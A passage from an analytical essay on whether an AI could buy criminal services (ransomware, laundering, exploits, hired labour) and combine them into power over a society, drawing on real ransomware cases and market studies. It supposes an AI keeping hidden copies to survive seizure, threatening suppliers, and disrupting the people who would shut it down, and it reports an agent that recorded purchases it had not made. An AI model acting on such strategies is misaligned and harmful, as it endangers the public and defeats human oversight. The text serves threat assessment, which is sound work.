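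An AI could also get into trouble by cheating its suppliers. One of the two researchers who studied the marketplace in February applied for a job following an Instagram page. He followed the page, sent a screenshot and never received a reply or any money. Workers who have this experience often enough will ask for payment in advance, and an honest AI customer would then bear the risk of fraud.

### Twenty suppliers at once

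An AI agent did badly in one of the few tests of handling many suppliers at the same time, though this seems an obvious strength for software. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune sent requests to an Andon Labs agent assigned to buy supplies for the event. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods only just arrived in time. Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, said the agent was very good at a single task but got overwhelmed when people asked for a hundred things in parallel.

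One remedy is to run a separate copy of the AI for each supplier. *Project Vend* gives this some support, because the shop did better after Anthropic gave custom clothing sales to a separate agent. But someone still has to coordinate the copies, and the manager agent in that experiment shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A seller who found a trick that worked on one copy could use it on the others or share it on a forum, whereas twenty human buyers would not all fall for the same trick.

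An AI doesn't get bored while it waits three months for a reliable forger, but it has to pay for its servers the whole time, and the longer it waits, the more time the hosting company has to notice something odd.

### No prison, but a power switch

Fear of arrest keeps some people away from criminal services, as the British advertisements warning booter customers seem to show. Such a warning would affect an AI only if exposure threatened its plans. A system that needed only one attack and did not care what happened afterwards could ignore the police.

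An AI with long-term plans would have more to lose than a human in some respects. If police seize a fraudster's servers, he still has his skills, his friends and a place to live, and he can start again after prison, whereas an AI that loses every computer it runs on loses everything. It could keep copies with several hosting companies, but each company could keep records, and every purchase would add to the risk of exposure. How well an AI could survive this way is conjecture. The shopkeeping tests don't help, because the companies that ran them wanted the agents to stay online.

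### Would the seller know that his customer was an AI?

Many sellers would have no reason to find out whether a customer is an AI, and a booter's software treats every customer the same way. Even people who sell their own labour may not be able to tell. In February, the marketplace's records listed the requester as "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task that arrived through a channel for software.

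The best counterargument is that a long relationship gives a seller many chances to notice that a customer is an AI. A launderer who talks to a customer every week might become suspicious of perfect grammar at four in the morning, or of someone who never agrees to meet. He could also test the customer by hiding an instruction in a message, which a person would ignore and a weaker model might follow. Even a seller who never guessed that the customer was an AI could cut it off, because a customer who behaves strangely might be a police officer.

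### Would he care?

Sellers in these markets often ask few questions, as undercover customers of AudiA6 found. An AI might even be an attractive customer, because it wouldn't boast to friends or give evidence against its supplier in return for a shorter sentence.

People on the legal marketplace also applied for work that should have worried them. Mehta and Deshkumar found tasks that appeared to involve fraud, such as opening accounts in bulk or impersonating people in job interviews. One request for email accounts attracted 87 applications, and a task related to the interviews attracted 72, both well above the median. Some applicants may not have read the descriptions closely, and applying does not show that they would have done the work. Still, neither the nature of the work nor the site's reputation for letting software hire people deterred them from applying.

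A careful criminal has good reasons to refuse an AI customer, however. If the AI runs on a company's servers, that company may store every message the seller sends. He can't easily find or threaten an AI that betrays him. The police could also run hundreds of AI customers, and a seller who suspected he was talking to an AI would then have to consider that it might be theirs. An attack by an AI acting alone would probably draw far more attention than another stolen mailbox, and few launderers would want their wallet addresses to turn up in the investigation.

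These reasons matter most to people who sell a risky service by hand and least to those who run automated shops. This puts an AI buyer at a disadvantage, because it would mainly need services that depend on people.

### Blackmail and rewards

A seller who identified his customer as an AI could also keep selling to it at a higher price by threatening to report it to its hosting company or the exchange that holds its coins. The threat works only if he knows which companies those are. Someone who sold it a batch of stolen passwords may have only a username and a wallet address, while the person who signed the lease on its building knows where its computers are. The suppliers the AI depends on most would therefore be in the best position to blackmail it.

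Paying a seller who threatened to expose the AI would not solve the problem, because he could demand money again the next month. The AI could threaten him in return, since it would have a record of his crimes and could not be imprisoned for its own. If both would lose by talking, both might stay silent. This protects the AI only from suppliers who know they have committed a crime. A courier who thought he had an ordinary job would have much less to fear from going to the police.

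A reward could also persuade a seller to inform on the AI. Suppose he earns a profit of 200 dollars a month from the AI and expects to do so for two years. Keeping quiet is worth at most 4,800 dollars to him, so a reward of 10,000 dollars would be worth more, provided he could collect it without being charged himself. If a government offered a reward for information about an AI buying criminal services, even a small fraction of the one for LockBit's leader, an AI with twenty suppliers would have to pay each of them enough to turn the reward down.

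## Can bought services add up to power over a society?

The argument's fifth premise is that purchases can combine into an outcome that matters. An AI could buy services successfully and still achieve little, since twenty successful attacks on schools would not give it any say in how a country is run. Ransomware groups that use affiliates or hired staff have done the most harm in attacks on a fuel pipeline, a government and a company that processes medical claims. These cases are the best evidence of what such groups can do to a society, although the attackers seem to have wanted only money.

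### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021, criminals using ransomware from DarkSide, which supplied it to affiliates, attacked Colonial Pipeline, the source of about half the fuel used on the US East Coast, according to Fortune (2021). Geek News Central's *U.S. Department of Justice Seized $2.3M in Bitcoin from Ransomware Hackers* (2021) reports that they reached only the company's business computers. A Colonial supervisor halted the pipeline in case the malware spread, because the business network had links to the one that controlled the pipeline, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*.

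The Colonial pipeline stayed shut for five days, which led to fuel shortages and higher prices, according to Argus Media's *Colonial Pipeline acted quickly after hack* (2021). The federal government declared an emergency in 17 states. Colonial paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin because its executives thought paying would let them restart faster. A month later, the company was still restoring its financial systems.

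The attackers kept little of the money. US authorities seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins within a month, according to *DOJ Seizes Millions in Ransom Paid to Colonial Pipeline Hackers*, a note by the law firm Kramer Levin. The price of bitcoin had fallen, so the seized coins were worth $2.3 million, about half of what Colonial had paid. The remaining 11.3 coins were worth roughly $400,000 at the same price.

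DarkSide closed a week after the attack. According to Geek News Central, DarkSide told affiliates that an unknown police force had seized its servers and cryptocurrency. Kramer Levin says the group cited its own financial success and pressure from US law enforcement.

### Costa Rica

In April and May 2022, ransomware groups attacked 27 public institutions in Costa Rica. Conti disabled the finance ministry's tax and customs systems. Six weeks later another group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which had to shut down its systems for medical records and collecting contributions. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated research centre, reports that the effects lasted until the end of June. More than 3,000 teachers missed their pay until the government agreed to advance it. A trade association representing the businesses that lost money estimated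 that the customs shutdown cost about 125 million dollars in its first two days.

Conti demanded 20 million dollars and Hive reportedly wanted 5 million, but Costa Rica's government refused to pay. The attackers had stolen 672 gigabytes of data and published almost all of it, according to *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022) by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute.

This is the only one of the three cases in which the attackers talked about political power. Conti threatened to overthrow the government if it did not pay, according to Bitdefender. The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022) reports that the outgoing president thought the attack was meant to threaten the country's stability during the transition. But the new president took office and declared an emergency the same day. The United States,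 Israel, Spain and Microsoft helped to restore services, and the US government offered $10 million for information about Conti's leaders. Conti's threat came with a ransom demand, so it was probably meant to pressure the government into paying rather than a real plan to overthrow it.

The case is weaker evidence that offensive capability can be rented than it first appears. Conti paid salaries to many of the people who broke into networks, so a customer could not simply have ordered this attack. Conti and Hive may also not have been separate groups. Experts told Krebs on Security (2022) that the same criminals were probably behind both attacks, and that Hive was helping Conti to rebrand and evade sanctions.

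### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It processes 15 billion transactions a year and handles one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*.

In February 2024 an affiliate of BlackCat used a stolen password to log in to Change Healthcare through a remote-access page that lacked multi-factor authentication. Nine days later the affiliate launched the ransomware. Witty (2024), the chief executive of Change's parent company, told the US Senate in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* that the company had immediately cut the connections to Change's data centres. This kept the malware from spreading but also stopped claims processing.

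Of the three cases, this one looks most like a buyer combining purchases. The affiliate rented the ransomware and may have bought the password. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG’s Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss*, Nebraska's attorney general alleges that someone had posted a junior customer support employee's login in a Telegram group known for selling stolen credentials. But the affiliate still had to create administrator accounts, copy the data and disable the backups as well as the main systems, which a novice with the same password and ransomware might not have been able to do.

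Within about two weeks 99 per cent of pharmacies could process claims again, but after ten weeks Change's own payments were still at 86 per cent of their earlier level. Some doctors and clinics reportedly could not file claims for eight months. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, the American Hospital Association found that 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patient care and 33 per cent had more than half of their revenue disrupted. The association represents hospitals in their dispute with the company, but the company's loans of about 9 billion dollars to healthcare providers also suggest severe harm.

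Witty confirmed that he had decided to pay the ransom. BlackCat kept the $22 million, including its affiliate's share, and shut down. The affiliate then took his copy of the data to another group, which demanded a second ransom but did not receive it. The affiliate may have earned nothing, even though he had stolen information about 192.7 million people and stopped a large part of a national payment system.

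### Attacks since 2024

| Victim | What stopped | How long | Suspected attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Car production in Britain | Five weeks, with full recovery expected after about four months | A loose hacking collective |
| University of Mississippi Medical Center, 2026 | Outpatient surgery, scans and electronic records | Nine days | A ransomware group |
| Stryker, a medical technology company, 2026 | Devices on the corporate network, which the attackers wiped | Three weeks | A pro-Iranian group |
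| Suisun City, California, 2026 | The city's computer network, including emergency call routing | About six weeks until the city hall fully reopened | Not publicly identified |
| European supermarkets, 2026 | Refrigeration, so that food spoiled | Two waves, in October and November | Iranian groups, according to France, for the first wave |
| Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, 2026 | Nothing reported, but 6.3 billion dollars stolen | – | A North Korean group, according to the FBI |

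The 2026 cases come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026* (2026). The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost Britain about £1.9 billion and harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that it was the most economically damaging hack in British history, but that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, which rates such events, put it at only category 3 out of 5. Published accounts do not establish whether the attackers rented anything.

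States or groups that support them seem to have carried out several of the most serious attacks of 2026. These attackers may buy some of what they use, but they also have staff, long-term funding and often a government that won't arrest them. We therefore can't infer from these cases what a private customer could do with the same tools.

### What money can buy at the top of the market

A buyer with a well-defended target might want a zero-day, which is an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to fix. Criminal markets mostly sell something less valuable.

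In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) studied exploit sales between 2010 and 2017 on what appears to be the same Russian-language forum that held trials for accused sellers. He needed about six months to get in. He found 22 sellers with 38 packages containing exploits for 57 different flaws.

| Package | Number | Median price (dollars) | Price range (dollars) |
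|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits sold separately | 26 | 3,000 | 100–8,000 |
| Exploits built into malware | 6 | 1,250 | 420–4,000 |
| Rented exploit kits | 6 | 400 | 150–2,000 |

An exploit kit is a server that tries several exploits on each visitor's computer. The prices are based on a rental of two or three weeks. Kits became cheaper over the period, while malware packages became more expensive. On average, an exploit appeared in a package about a year and a half after the flaw it used became public, so a victim who had installed updates would usually have been safe.

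Allodi excluded zero-days from his main analysis, but an earlier sample of 50 forum posts suggests they were rare. Only one post advertised a zero-day. It drew 44 replies, and he found no evidence that anyone bought it.

People who find such flaws tend to sell them elsewhere, as van Wegberg and colleagues noted. Companies that turn them into spyware generally say they sell only to governments, and they often need an export licence for each sale. They vet the buyer as well as the payment. An AI with ten million dollars would have to impersonate a police force convincingly for months, or find an official willing to buy the spyware on its behalf and then trust him with it.

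An AI might find it easier to discover a flaw, as GPT-6 Astra did in Irregular's tests, than to buy one. Vetting buyers would then matter most for AI systems that are worse at hacking.

### How well do sellers' limits hold?

Criminal sellers also restrict what customers may do, mainly to protect themselves. Allodi notes that Russian criminals are known to make malware that doesn't attack former Soviet countries, so that local police will leave them alone. The developer can build this limit into the program, so that customers have to follow it. But not everyone follows the rule. The banking trojan that Paquet-Clouston and colleagues studied infected phones in Russia.

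The forum in Allodi's study tightened its admission rules after Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, but had relaxed them again by 2017.

After the Colonial Pipeline attack, several large Russian-language forums banned advertisements for ransomware. The ban may have made it harder for new suppliers to find affiliates, but it did not stop the trade. Suppliers could recruit elsewhere or advertise for "pentesters", as KillSec later did. The attacks on Costa Rica and Change Healthcare both came after the ban, and dozens of new ransomware groups appeared in the year to March 2026.

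Rules against attacking particular kinds of victim are harder to enforce because the supplier loses money by enforcing them. LockBit's supposed expulsion of the affiliate who attacked a children's hospital did not stop him. A supplier who approves every copy of the program, as KillSec did, could refuse a dangerous target, but whether he would depends on the consequences he expects for himself. DarkSide's owners may not have foreseen that an attack on one company's office computers would close petrol stations.

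### Many attacks at once

One argument that bought services could add up to power over a society is that each one is cheap and an AI could buy many in parallel. If enough small things failed together, the AI would not need to defeat a country's defences at any one point.

If attacks start at a steady rate, the average number of victims out of action at any moment is

attacks per day × share that succeed × days each victim is out of action

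KillSec is suspected of about 1,000 attacks in about two years, or 1.4 a day, and around half apparently succeeded. If every successful attack had stopped the victim's work for 30 days, about 21 victims would have been out of action at any time (1.4 × 0.5 × 30). This is an overestimate, since KillSec sometimes only stole data. But 21 is not far below the 27 institutions attacked in Costa Rica, so one medium-sized criminal group might have enough capacity to disrupt a small country.

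That capacity is hard to aim at one place. KillSec could attack whoever had weak security, but a buyer who had to hit particular ministries and hospitals could not choose targets that way. At KillSec's success rate, the buyer would need 1.8 attacks a day to keep 27 institutions out of action. If only one attack in twenty succeeded, he would need 18 a day.

A buyer could reduce the number of attacks needed by finding an organisation on which many others depend. The attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare each began at a single company and affected much of the United States. These cases support the worry about cheap attacks more than any count of victims does, because the affiliate who attacked Change needed only one unprotected login. However, nobody sells a reliable list of such organisations and their weak points, and it is unclear whether the attackers in either case knew in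 advance how much disruption they would cause. Competitors can also take over some of the disabled company's work, as they did for Change.

### Can one attack pay for the next?

A successful attack can bring in far more than it costs, so an AI might start by buying cheap services and use the proceeds of its attacks to buy more expensive ones. The $22 million ransom from the Change Healthcare attack would have bought many booter subscriptions, stolen passwords and forged documents.

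Spending the ransom on anything better would have been harder. At the listed prices, one customer could have bought or rented all 38 packages that Allodi found over seven years for about 92,000 dollars. The ransom was more than 200 times that amount, but there was nothing further to buy on that forum. Even in this busy market, only about three new exploit sellers appeared each year.

A shortage of software doesn't necessarily stop a buyer, since one exploit can work on thousands of computers. Shortages matter more for services that people perform. A gang can't copy an experienced intruder, and if it suddenly wanted fifty of them, it would have to offer more pay, hire less capable ones or tell many strangers about its plans.

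Large thefts also attract attention. The thieves who robbed Binance took 6.3 billion dollars, and the exchange froze about 3 billion of it. The remaining 3.3 billion is about a fifth of what Chainalysis estimates the Chinese-language laundering networks handled in 2025, so a launderer would almost certainly notice such a customer. The thieves had also spent months deceiving several of Binance's engineers, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so the theft doesn't suggest that a beginner could work up to this level by reinvesting small profits.

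### How fast do sellers and police react?

Sceptics expect suppliers to back out when an attack becomes dangerous to them, and the record partly supports this. DarkSide closed within a week of the attack on Colonial Pipeline, Conti fell apart within months of the attacks on Costa Rica, and police shut down Hive in January 2023. BlackCat closed soon after the attack on Change Healthcare, though it may have done so mainly to keep its affiliate's money.

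In every case the suppliers left after the harm had begun. Colonial paid the ransom on 8 May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*, and DarkSide closed six days later. The tendency of nervous suppliers to leave therefore does little to prevent the first large attack, but it is a serious obstacle to someone who needs the same supplier for a second and a third.

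An AI could try to avoid this by preparing every attack in secret and starting them all on the same day. It would then need to keep access to many networks without anyone noticing. The intruder at Change managed this for nine days in one network. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an intruder has a 2 per cent chance of discovery each day in each network, and waits nine days in 27 of them. The chance that nobody discovers any of the intrusions is

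0.98^(9 × 27) ≈ 0.007

or less than 1 per cent. On average he would still have access to 22 or 23 of the networks at the end, which might be enough. But if he had used the same tools or suppliers throughout, the first discovery could help defenders find the rest.

The response to the Costa Rican attacks also suggests that wider attacks bring in stronger opponents. Local police may respond when a clinic loses its files, but Costa Rica got help from three foreign governments and one of the world's largest software companies.

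### Stopping things and running them

None of these attackers gained control over the operations they disrupted. DarkSide's affiliate could not decide where Colonial's fuel went, and Conti could not collect Costa Rica's taxes. The attackers who hit Colonial and UnitedHealth did not decide the extent of the disruption either, because both companies shut down or disconnected systems as a precaution.

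Extortion is the main way to turn disruption into obedience, and it worked on two companies that could make one payment and hope the attack would end. Costa Rica's government refused to pay. Political demands would probably be harder to win, because a company can pay a ransom quietly, while a government has to change a law or give up an office in public. The government would also have little reason to believe that the attacker would stop, particularly after the ransom paid for Change's data failed to secure it.

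However, some aims, such as delaying an investigation, distracting officials or damaging a rival, require only disruption. The group that wiped Stryker's devices did not ask for a ransom, but hospitals still had to postpone some operations. An AI trying to avoid a shutdown might benefit if the people responsible for shutting it down had no working computers for a week, although it would also lose any service it needed from the networks it had disabled.

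We can't tell from the criminals' record how far such an attempt would get, because they were after profit. A ransomware affiliate has to reveal himself to get paid, and he has no reason to stay in a ministry's network once it has refused to pay. Someone who wanted influence would do better to stay hidden, read officials' messages and perhaps alter a few. State spies are a closer comparison, but they work for governments that can use what they learn and protect them if they're caught.
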